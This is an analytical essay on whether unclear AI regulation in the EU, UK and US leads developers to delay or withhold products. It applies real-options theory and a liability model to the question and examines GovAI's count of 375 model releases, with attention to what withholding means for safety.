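# Does regulatory uncertainty lead AI developers to withhold products, and what does that mean for safety?

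## What withholding is and how rules come to be uncertain

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union with that year's software release. In its notice, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition between large online platforms. A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, responded that the act did not forbid the launch and that the decision was Apple's alone (Newsday, 2026).

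Withholding is a company's choice to keep an AI product, or part of it, out of a market where it could have offered it. Companies often give unclear regulation as the reason. Withholding matters for safety because governments regulate AI partly to keep dangerous products away from the public, and a product that never reaches a market cannot do much damage there. But it cannot do any good there either, and the people who wanted it may turn to something worse. Markeviciute (2026), in a commentary for Euronews, wrote that a growing number of technology companies delay features in the EU or hold them back entirely, though this is an impression that has not been checked against a count of launches.

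### Forms of withholding

The mildest form of withholding is delay, when a product reaches one market weeks or months after the others. Non-release means that it never arrives. The two are hard to tell apart at the time because companies seldom promise never to launch. Apple, for example, called Siri AI "delayed" but gave no date for it. A company may also release a product without some of its features or on only some devices, as Apple did by offering Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and its Vision Pro headset.

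Under trusted access, a developer releases a model only to users it has selected and vetted. The best-known recent case is Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. No statute required the restriction, which shows that companies also hold products back for their own reasons.

Withdrawal takes away something people already use. In March 2024, Google removed the link to Google Maps from its visual search results in an effort to comply with the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission says in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that it neither imposed nor endorsed that change. A government can also force a withdrawal, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

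In the last form, the company never builds the product, which leaves almost no trace. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society organisations about the EU's AI law in 15 sessions in September and October 2025, then held a workshop with 15 participants. The consequences that came up included avoidance of AI or of products that the law classes as high-risk, longer development times and sceptical investors. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have tilted the sample toward firms with complaints. Interviews on this scale can establish that some companies think this way but not how many do, and launch records cannot fill the gap because they don't include products that were never built.

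### Doubt, cost and dislike

Company statements tend to run together three reasons for withholding that have different remedies.

Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what a rule requires, when it will apply or how the authorities will enforce it. For example, a manufacturer may not know whether the software in its machine counts as a "safety component", and therefore as high-risk, under EU law.

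A rule's stringency is how much it costs to obey once its meaning is known. The Commission has specified how Apple must open nine iPhone connectivity features to other makers' headphones, watches and televisions, so the cost of that engineering comes from stringency rather than uncertainty.

Dislike is opposition to the rule itself. In September 2025, Apple asked the Commission to repeal the Digital Markets Act and replace it with a different law (Apple, 2025), a request that guidance could not satisfy.

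Uncertainty and stringency should have different effects once the authorities clarify a rule. If uncertainty keeps a product off the market, the company should release it or drop it for good soon after the question is settled. If stringency is the cause, clarification changes little, and it can even increase withholding when the clarified rule turns out to be the more expensive version to comply with. By Apple's own account, regulators had already told the company how they read the law, so its complaint about an "extreme interpretation" mostly reflects disagreement, with some remaining uncertainty about whether a court would side with Apple.

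Industry letters mix the reasons in the same way. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, a news article on the EU's AI law, executives at 163 companies called the draft law "bureaucratic" in 2023, and in 2025 a group of 110 companies asked for a postponement because the rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". Only "unclear" is directly about uncertainty. Overlapping or complex rules can cause doubt, but they also cost money even when everyone understands them.

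### The laws in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018, and the United Kingdom has kept it in similar form. It binds organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Its duties apply to companies of any size that handle personal data, including an AI developer that trains a model on people's posts or stores their conversations with a chatbot. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

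The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is much narrower. It binds only "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated for a particular service, such as an app store or an operating system, based on their turnover and number of users. A gatekeeper that runs an operating system must give rivals free access to the same features that its own services use, and this duty extends to AI built into a designated service. An AI laboratory without a designated service has no obligations under the DMA. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements, and as a last resort can order it to sell parts of its business.

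The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by risk. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, including importers, distributors, and the firms that build or use the systems. Most duties depend on a system's purpose. The act prohibits a few practices and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose model rules since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices (see also Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*), and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk or general-purpose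 rules.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and the rules for frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) come from the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply only to developers, and only to those above certain thresholds of computing power or revenue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compared these laws with other frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found a shared core of requirements. Developers must write and publish a safety framework, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The fines are small by European standards. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reported the same maximum for a first violation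 in New York.

A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $5 billion for a first DMA infringement, $3.5 billion for a practice that the AI Act prohibits, and $2 billion under GDPR. No company should expect to pay the maximum, but one that is unsure what a European rule means could still lose far more than one equally unsure about a state law.

American developers worry instead about whether state laws will last. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override them. A developer can know exactly what SB 53 requires but not whether it will be in force in two years.

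### How the AI Act's high-risk rules became uncertain

The AI Act's high-risk rules are a good example because their meaning, timing and enforcement were all uncertain at once. Legislators originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as hiring software. From then on, a provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, meet accuracy requirements and monitor the product after sale. To prepare, it needed to know whether its product was high-risk, what evidence of compliance would suffice and which authority would ask for it.

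The European Commission was legally required to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026, as the newsletter datalawgy (2026) notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It missed that deadline and released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May, about eleven weeks before the rules were to take effect. Another newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), gave the end of the year as the date for the final version. Even final guidelines would leave companies with some uncertainty. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, which rules only when a case reaches it, often years later.

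Technical standards were also late, which probably mattered more to engineers. The law can require a system to be accurate and robust, but European standards bodies have to turn that requirement into tests and documents. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, each provider has to interpret the law itself and hope the authority agrees. Many member states had not yet set up that authority.

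The EU's legislators conceded most of this when they amended the act. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in the standards and national frameworks. They also wrote that the original definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems fell under it, and that it risked covering systems that posed no danger to health or safety. The new definition depends largely on intended purpose. Software meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety counts, while software meant for convenience or efficiency generally does not. The concession is useful evidence because it comes from the institutions that wrote the rule rather than from companies that wanted less of it.

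The amendment also delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The postponement added to uncertainty while it was pending and reduced it once adopted. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. In between, the law in force set one date and the proposal another. In the spring of 2026, a company selling hiring software could spend heavily to be ready for August and risk wasting the money, or count on the delay and risk breaking the law if Parliament and Council failed to agree in time.

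Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, argued in January that the proposal was already creating legal uncertainty, slowing investment in compliance and unsettling the young profession of AI governance, while some governments floated retroactive fixes. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty* reported that critics feared further changes could deepen the confusion if the revisions failed. Industry groups took the opposite view and wanted enforcement put off until guidance and standards were ready. Both positions are plausible, and they concern different periods. The proposal unsettled plans for about eight months, and the adopted text then gave companies a later and firmer date. Slower spending on compliance is not withholding, since a firm that stops preparing because it expects a delay may keep selling its product. Some participants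 whom Hacker and colleagues heard from raised vague compliance and "calculated non-compliance" as responses to the act, so uncertainty can also lead companies to release products despite the legal risk.

One provision of the amended act gives providers a reason to launch high-risk systems before the new rules apply in December 2027, rather than withhold them. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then, it may go on selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as a significant change, which is a serious question for software that its maker updates every few weeks.

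The amendment left other points open. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which requirements no longer apply where product-safety law already gives equal protection, and publish guidance on combining the two sets of rules. Rules for AI in machinery will come through a separate regulation. A maker of AI-equipped medical devices knows when it must comply, but not yet everything it must do.

### Three possible effects on safety

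If a company withholds a product because of a rule or uncertainty about one, three consequences for safety are possible, and each may or may not occur in a given case.

Withholding a product reduces risk if the product was dangerous and people go without it, or if the company uses the extra time to fix it. It does not reduce risk if the product was harmless, or if the company spends the delay on legal paperwork and releases the same system a year later. Withholding can also cause harm if the product would have prevented it, for example if hospitals have to go without a good diagnostic tool.

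Displacement is the shift of users, developers or risk to another jurisdiction or supplier when a product is withheld. Someone who cannot get one chatbot may choose a rival with weaker safeguards, or an open-weight model, which its maker cannot recall because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. If enough people did this, it would cancel any gain from withholding the original product. If most people keep using the software they already had, there is little displacement.

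Withholding could strengthen large incumbents or weaken them. It is usually said to strengthen them because a big company can pay lawyers to resolve a doubt that drives a small one out of the market. Participants in the study by Hacker and colleagues raised both the disproportionate burden on smaller firms and the use of compliance as a competitive advantage. But the DMA binds only very large companies, and when one of them withholds a product, its rivals may gain room to compete. The Commission argued against exempting Siri AI because the exemption might have entrenched Apple in the AI market, so it saw the launch as the danger to competition. Concentration has mixed effects on safety, since a market with a few large suppliers is easier to supervise but leaves more people exposed to any one supplier's mistake.

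## When it pays a developer to wait: the economic theory

A company can expect a product to make money and still do better by delaying it. Economists explain this with the option value of waiting, the gain from postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse step until the firm knows more. Under this theory, uncertainty about a rule can delay a launch even when the rule's expected cost would not. The theory also gives reasons to expect longer delays for some AI products than for others.

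### Why doubt can delay a profitable launch

The basic argument comes from the economist Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), which considers a firm that cannot get its money back once it has invested, but learns more about the project over time. Investing early brings in profit sooner, but waiting may reveal a reason not to invest. Under the rule in his 1980 working paper of the same title, the firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. This holds even if the firm has no fear of risk and cares only about its average profit.

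*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) builds a general theory of investment on this kind of reasoning. The argument requires that future profits are uncertain, that the firm cannot recoup some of its costs, and that it can choose when to invest (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997, *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*). Such a firm holds something like a financial call option, a right to buy without any obligation to do so. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost.

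Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch an AI assistant in Europe. The launch would cost €50 million for translation, local support and legal work, none of which the company could recover. In a year, regulators will decide how to interpret the law. There is a 60% chance that they choose a lenient interpretation, which would make the market worth €100 million to the company, and a 40% chance that they choose a strict one, which would make it worth €20 million.

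If the company launches now, the market is worth €68 million on average (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20), which leaves an expected gain of €18 million after the €50 million launch cost. If it waits a year and the lenient reading prevails, it launches and gains €45 million (100 − 50 − 5), because the delay loses it €5 million in profit. Under the strict reading it stays out and gains nothing, since launching would cost €50 million and earn only €20 million. Waiting is therefore worth €27 million on average (0.6 × 45), so the company waits even though launching at once would have been profitable on average.

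The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Launch now (€ million) | Wait a year (€ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 27 | Wait |
| Market worth a certain 68 | 18 | 13 | Launch |
| Launch cost fully recoverable | 30 | 27 | Launch |
| Waiting costs 25 | 18 | 15 | Launch |
| Lenient market worth 1,000 | 558 | 567 | Wait |
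| Strict market worth 45 | 28 | 27 | Launch |

If the market were certain to be worth €68 million, the average value of the uncertain one, the company would enter at once. Uncertainty alone therefore causes the delay in the original case.

If the company could recover its whole launch cost by withdrawing, the strict reading would cost it nothing, and launching now would be the better choice. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, likewise found that being able to sell an investment later increases the incentive to make it. Partial recovery may not be enough, though. In the example, launching now beats waiting only if the company can recover more than €42.5 million, or 85% of its cost.

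The company also launches immediately if waiting a year would cost it more than €20 million, as it might for a product with a short life.

If the regulators choose the strict reading, the developer never releases the product. An outsider would notice no change, since the product was already unavailable, but the cause is now the strictness of the rule rather than uncertainty about it.

The effect can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found in simulations that waiting until a project's benefits were twice its cost could be best, under assumptions the paper treated as quite ordinary.

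### Why only the bad news matters

Raising the value of the lenient market from €100 million to €1 billion does not change the company's choice. It would launch after a lenient reading anyway, so it earns the larger amount whether or not it waits. Waiting only changes what happens after a strict reading. Economists call this the bad news principle. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) states that, given the current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends on how bad the possible bad news is, and the possible good news makes no difference.

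The phrase "given the current return" matters because a bigger market usually also means more lost profit during the wait. If a year's delay in the billion-euro market cost €50 million instead of €5 million, waiting would be worth €540 million and launching €558 million, so the company would launch. Large markets do attract early launches, but the reason is the sales a company would give up by staying out.

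A regulator can therefore end a delay more effectively by softening the worst case than by improving the best one. Raising the strict market's value from €20 million to €45 million is enough to make the company launch, even though it would still lose money under the strict reading. Maoz reached a related conclusion that if regulation cuts profits only above the level at which a firm would enter anyway, it lowers the value of the business without changing the decision to enter. By the same logic, duties that begin only once a developer has very large revenue, as in New York's RAISE Act, should do little to delay a small developer's first launch.

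Waiting can make sense even when a strict reading is unlikely. In the example, it becomes the better choice once the probability of a strict reading passes one in seven, about 14%. Launching at once remains profitable on average until that probability reaches 62.5%. Between those two figures, the company holds back a product it expects to be profitable.

The value of waiting depends on when the uncertainty will clear up as well as on the probabilities. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty unlikely to clear up soon does not affect the decision, since a firm gains nothing by waiting for news that isn't coming. If the regulators in the example needed five years to decide and the company lost €5 million in profit each year, waiting would be worth only €15 million, so the company would launch.

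Under the EU AI Act, companies have a reason to wait for guidelines with a publication date, but not for a judgment from the EU's Court of Justice that may be years away. Promising to clarify a rule can therefore delay launches in the short run. Missed deadlines make this worse. A company that believed each new date for the high-risk guidelines could have kept waiting a little longer, even though it would have launched at the start had it known how long the process would take.

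Bernanke's example suggests that investment can surge when uncertainty ends. He imagined an economy that imports energy, just after the exporting countries have formed a cartel. At first investors doubt that the cartel will last, and they keep buying machines that use a lot of energy. Then its future becomes so unclear that they stop investing, although both energy-intensive and energy-saving machines would earn a positive return. Once the cartel looks permanent, they put all the money they have held back into energy-saving machines. If regulatory uncertainty works the same way, launches should pause while a question is open and bunch soon after it is settled.

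People seem to reason roughly like this when the choice is simple enough. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* reports a laboratory experiment in which the decisions of students and professional traders broadly fitted the theory, including the bad news principle. A product launch, however, involves many people with different interests. A legal department that takes the blame for fines but gets no credit for sales may want to wait longer than the theory recommends.

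A company can also choose something between a full launch and no launch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, and adds a pilot project as a third choice. The pilot costs a limited amount and lets the business learn something it could not learn by waiting. A developer can do something similar by releasing a product to a small group or in one country. But such a pilot mostly shows whether customers like the product, and it resolves doubt about the law only if a regulator responds to it.

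### Rivals and deadlines that reward early release

Waiting has value only if the company can still launch later on similar terms. Dixit and Pindyck discuss industries where it can't, because competitors use up the good land or mineral reserves and the cost of entry rises. When later entry becomes impossible, the option to wait disappears, and the company should invest whenever it expects revenue to exceed cost.

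Rivals can have the same effect on an AI launch. Suppose the company in the example sees a one-in-three chance that a competitor will take the whole European market while it waits. The value of waiting then falls from €27 million to €18 million, the same as the value of launching at once. If the chance is any higher, launching at once is the better choice.

Competition can also make firms wait longer to invest. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms with competing research projects and a patent that only one of them can win. The 1999 draft of the paper describes two outcomes. In the first, fear of the rival reduces the value of waiting, and one firm invests before the other. In the second, both firms wait longer than a single firm without competitors would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) repeats Weeds's comparison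 of such firms to marathon runners, who pace one another and put off the sprint until the course ahead is clear.

When an unclear rule binds every competitor, each might wait for another to launch first. The first to launch takes the legal risk, and the others can see how the regulator reacts without taking it themselves. One launch could then set off several more. When a rule binds only one company, as the Digital Markets Act often does, that company's rivals are free to launch, so it has more to lose by waiting unless its customers are unlikely to switch.

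The race among frontier developers appears to be close. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models frontier releases as a game in which developers try to get ahead of one another, and finds that the leading developer's median release comes one week after a rival's. At that pace, waiting a year would be very expensive. But a developer can keep its place in the worldwide race by launching in the United States first, so the main pressure to launch in Europe is the risk of losing customers there.

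The 2025 paper on shared catastrophic risk models an extreme race, in which players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Each player believes that if it waits, its opponent will either succeed and dominate or fail and cause a global disaster. Waiting protects nobody in that model, so the players hurry even when they know the danger. Ordinary products have much lower stakes. A company that reaches Europe six months after a competitor loses some customers but can try to win them back.

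The AI Act's transition periods reward early release more directly. A general-purpose model released after 2 August 2025 had to meet the act's duties for such models at once, while one already on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale works the same way.

The bad news principle explains why such an exemption can have a large effect. Suppose a product launched before the deadline were exempt from the strict rules for a few years, raising the value of the European market under the strict reading from €20 million to €60 million. Launching now would then be worth €34 million and waiting €27 million, so the exemption would reverse the decision to wait by changing only the bad outcome.

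This incentive can make products less safe. A developer facing a deadline may release a system before it has finished testing. To keep the exemption, it may then avoid substantial redesigns, including some that would make the system safer. The incentive is weaker where products change quickly. A two-year exemption is worth little for a chatbot model that its developer will replace within six months, because the exemption won't cover the replacement. Hiring software or a machine with embedded AI may stay on sale for years with few changes, so the incentive is probably strongest for those products.

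### Vague standards can cause too much caution or too little

A developer also has to decide how careful to be with a product it does launch. Many laws require "reasonable" care or "appropriate" safeguards without giving a number. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, examines how a profit-seeking firm responds to a standard it cannot predict. Their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) returns to the question.

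In their model a firm chooses a level of risk, *x*. More risk brings the firm a benefit *B(x)*, for instance by saving money on safety work, and imposes expected harm *L(x)* on other people. The best level for society, *x\**, is the point at which a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. A court holds the firm liable if its risk exceeds a limit that the firm does not know in advance. *F(x)* is the probability that this happens, and a liable firm pays for the whole harm. Its expected profit is

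*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*

and at *x\** a small increase in risk changes that profit by

*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*

where the prime marks a rate of change. If the result is positive, the firm gains by taking more risk than is best for society. If it is negative, the firm gains by taking less. The positive term is there because the firm may escape liability and leave others to bear the extra harm. The negative term is there because extra risk also makes the firm more likely to pay for all of the harm, including the part that it would have caused at the lower level of risk.

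Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people €100 million. Reducing that chance by one percentage point would cost the company €1 million, which equals the expected harm it would prevent, so 10% is the best level. The company thinks that the legal limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5% and 15%, and that the authorities catch every violation.

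At a 10% risk, the company has an even chance of being liable. Cutting the risk by one point reduces the expected harm by €1 million, which saves the company about half of that, or €0.5 million. The cut also lowers its chance of liability by ten percentage points, which saves it about another €1 million because the expected harm is €10 million. The company saves €1.5 million by spending €1 million, so it becomes more cautious than is best for society. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, the saving drops to €0.75 million, and the company takes too much risk. The saving equals the cost when the authorities catch two thirds of violations.

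The uncertain limit in this example is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, yet the errors do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell also found that firms that dislike risk are even more cautious. But when liable firms pay only for the harm above the legal limit, uncertainty always leads them to take too much risk, because a slight violation costs them almost nothing.

Fines under the AI Act depend on turnover instead of harm, so even a modest breach could in principle be expensive. That should make a company cautious if it expects to be caught. A small firm in a country that has not yet set up an enforcement authority is much less likely to be caught. The same vague rule could therefore make a well-known company too cautious and an obscure one careless, which would fit the "calculated non-compliance" that Hacker and colleagues heard about in their interviews. The much smaller fines under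 California's SB 53 give a large developer much less reason to be overcautious.

Companies may dislike vague rules even when the rules barely change what they do. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a firm usually responds to greater uncertainty by adjusting its compliance slightly, which gains it very little, while the increased chance that a regulator will disapprove of its conduct directly reduces its profit. In a 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. They therefore expect large, well-advised companies to accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. This suggests caution in reading industry letters about unclear regulation, because companies may sincerely object to it and still launch their products on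 schedule.

### Which AI launches are hard to reverse

The worked example depends heavily on the €50 million that the company cannot recover, and for AI products the unrecoverable cost of a launch is often smaller than it looks. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but the company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to offer the model in Europe, so the training cost should not affect the decision. Only the costs of the European launch count, such as legal work and local support, along with any penalty for conduct after the launch.

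A hosted feature runs on the company's own servers, which makes its launch the easiest kind to reverse. If a regulator objects, the company can switch the feature off in one country and leave it running elsewhere. Under the theory, developers should launch hosted features early and withdraw them if the news is bad, so regulatory uncertainty should lead to withdrawals more than to long delays. When a company keeps a hosted feature out of a market for years, the cost of complying with the rule, or the company's dislike of it, is a more likely explanation than uncertainty.

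Withdrawing a feature doesn't reverse all the effects of launching it, though. A regulator can still fine the company for what happened while the feature was available, and users resent losing a feature they rely on. In the example, the company had to be able to recover 85% of its cost for launching to beat waiting, and the risk of a large fine could put a hosted feature below that threshold. A feature built into a gatekeeper's operating system can be harder to reverse, because withdrawing it doesn't recover the money spent on any engineering that the Digital Markets Act required.

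Models trained on disputed data are different because the hard-to-reverse step, training, comes before the launch. If a regulator decides that a developer had no right to train on people's posts, the developer usually cannot remove them from the finished model and may have to train again. A cautious developer should therefore wait for an answer before training or leave the disputed data out. After training, it still has to decide whether offering the model in the regulator's country would add to its legal exposure. The theory implies that developers will delay releases in the places where the data came from, then release fairly soon after the regulator gives an answer they can accept.

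An open-weight release is the hardest kind to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the weights. Uncertainty about legal responsibility for what others do with a model should therefore delay an open-weight release more than a hosted version of the same model. A developer might offer the hosted version first and publish the weights later or not at all.

Regional delay does not work well for open weights, because once a developer publishes them anywhere, people in Europe can obtain them. The developer can exclude Europeans in its licence, which may reduce its legal exposure but won't keep the model out of Europe. To keep it out, the developer would have to postpone the release worldwide and give up much more than its European sales. In theory, developers are therefore more likely to release worldwide with a regional exclusion in the licence than to delay worldwide, unless the legal risk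 is also serious in their largest markets.

The developer also weighs only the losses it would bear itself, although most of the damage from a dangerous open-weight model could fall on other people, and the developer cannot recall the model after releasing it. The news it is waiting for may concern only the law. If a regulator announces that open-weight models are exempt from some duty, the developer's reason to wait disappears, even if nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

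## Release records: 375 model launches in the US, the EU and the UK

Option theory explains why doubt about a rule might delay a launch, but only release records can show how often that happens. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind that underlie chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

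### How the count works

GovAI compared each model's European release with its American one. A release counts as delayed if Europeans got the model later than Americans did, and as a non-release if they never got it. For each case, the researchers then searched public sources for the most likely reason. This method detects regional withholding well, but it misses any model that a company postponed equally everywhere, even if the reason was European law.

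These counts give a short delay the same weight as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same weight as a flagship. To see whether the delays mattered, GovAI looked at which model ranked highest at any given time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of language model ability kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. UK users never had to wait for the top model, while EU users waited once, for 71 days, for the web app version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. That is a long time by the standards of this index. GPT-4 led it for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted only a little over three months.

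Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus through its API, the interface for building a model into other software, in the EU and the US at the same time. Since the model was already on sale in Europe, the way Anthropic trained it is unlikely to explain the delay to the consumer service. The obstacle more likely lay in the service itself, for instance in how the company would handle private users' conversations.

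Meta withheld models more often than any other company in the data, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK. The averages for all four companies therefore overstate how often the other three withheld models. If Meta made a fifth of the 375 releases, the other three together would have withheld about 7% of theirs in the EU and 5% in the UK.

### What the 68 cases are

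GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases, and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The 68 cases almost certainly involve fewer than 68 releases, because the total seems to count a release twice if a company delayed or withheld it in both the EU and the UK. Companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases (11% of 375) in the EU and about 26 (7%) in the UK, which add up to roughly 68. If every release affected in the UK was also affected in the EU, the 68 cases involve only about 41 releases.

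Nine cases had mainly other causes, including shortages of computing power, missing language support and products that were not ready. The remaining three cases were in neither group. Even if all twelve cases not attributed to regulation had occurred in the EU, regulation would still be the main cause for about 29 of the 41 releases withheld there. If GovAI judged the causes correctly, regulation was therefore the main reason for a late or missing EU release in between 8% and 11% of all launches.

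GovAI calls its attributions tentative and adds that regulation was not necessarily the only cause. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, was firmer in a statement quoted by Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He said European regulation, mainly GDPR, had "led" companies to delay some models and withhold others. Public sources are weak evidence for that claim. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame a regulator in public, and few companies want to disclose a chip shortage. On the other hand, a company in private talks with a regulator may say nothing about them. Public sources probably overstate the role of regulation more often than they understate it, so the figure of 56 is more likely to be too high than too low.

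The figure also doesn't separate uncertainty about a rule from the rule's strictness or a company's dislike of it. A company that can't tell whether GDPR allows its training data and a company that knows GDPR forbids it would both count as regulatory cases. The type of rule, the type of model, the trend over time and the difference between the EU and the UK offer some clues about which reason applied.

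### Why GDPR and not the AI Act

GovAI identified data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had delayed a release. Data protection law applies regardless of how dangerous a model's abilities are, so the releases it held back were not necessarily the riskiest ones.

Personal data is difficult partly because the law is unclear. GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and only two are practical for AI training, as Arnal (2025) explains in *AI at Risk in the EU*. One is the consent of each person. The other is "legitimate interest", which lets a company go ahead without asking, provided that its interest does not override people's rights. Until at least December 2024, it was unclear whether training a chatbot on years of social media posts passed that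 test. That month the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities coordinate, published an opinion on the question. Under the opinion, a company must identify a legitimate interest, show that the training is necessary for it, and weigh it against people's rights, including what they could reasonably expect. The board left each national authority to apply these steps case by case.

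GovAI also found that image, audio and real-time video models seemed to face greater barriers than text models. Uncertainty could explain this, since regulators had less experience with a chatbot that watches through a phone camera and records passers-by. Strict rules could also explain it, because GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, such as face or voice measurements that identify a person. But law may matter less than the pattern suggests, because these models are also the most likely to arrive late for practical reasons. Video takes more computing power than text, and a voice assistant has to understand each language it is sold in.

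The finding about the AI Act is weaker than it looked in headlines. The act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they overlapped with only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. In terms of the bad news principle, the bad news was still mild, because a developer that misread its duties risked little before August 2026 and could correct its mistake before then. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

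### Why delays became rarer

Delays and non-releases generally became less common over the period. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK, although developers restricted several models to trusted users. The earlier Euronews commentary reported the opposite impression, that companies are holding back more and more. Both could be right, because the commentary was about products and features, and GovAI counted only models.

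GovAI offers two explanations for the decline. One is that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The other is that companies that had started as research organisations became commercial ones, with experienced compliance teams and a stronger reason to sell everywhere. If clarification was the main cause, delays should have fallen soon after regulators provided it, and earlier in the UK, where it came sooner. If the companies' maturing was the main cause, delays should have fallen at different times for different companies, but at the same time in the EU and the UK for each company, and delays with no regulatory cause should have fallen too. A general downward trend is consistent with both explanations.

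A third possibility is that the rate of delay falls as companies release more successors to existing models, even if the law is no clearer than before. Most of the work of entering a market comes with the first launch, when the company sets up local legal terms, support and a complaints procedure. After that, a new model can replace the old one inside a service that Europeans already use. The theory also predicts this decline, because the cost a company cannot recover is much smaller for the tenth launch than for the first.

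### The EU and the UK under similar law

The comparison between the EU and the UK comes closest to a natural experiment, because the text of GDPR is almost the same in both places. The UK applies it through a single regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, while Arnal counts up to 46 authorities in the EU and the three other countries that follow GDPR, including one for each of Germany's 16 states. These authorities do not always agree. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular, the Italian authority moved to ban it while the French and Spanish ones opened investigations.

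The UK also handled the same question faster than the EU. In June 2024 Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed them in the UK about three months later, after talks with the regulator. In the EU, the EDPB's opinion came about six months after the pause, and national authorities still had to apply it. The British regulator never formally approved Meta's plan and told the company it must be able to show that it was complying. Meta therefore went ahead despite some remaining legal risk, as the theory predicts for a company that no longer expects the worst outcome.

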